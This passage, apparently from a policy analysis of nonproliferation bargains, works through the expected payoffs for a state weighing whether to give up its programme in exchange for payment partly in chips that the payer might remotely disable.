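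An honest capable state that takes the demanding option gains only 0.4 over refusing. It would still gain 0.2 if inspectors wrongly failed one honest state in ten and let those states keep their programmes. But half of its payment is in chips, and the features that stop it from misusing them might also let the payer switch them off. Governments have a reason to worry about this, because a temporary American order in June 2026 cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model. If the state thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance of losing the use of the chips, the demanding option is worth 0.2 less to it than refusing, so it keeps its programme.
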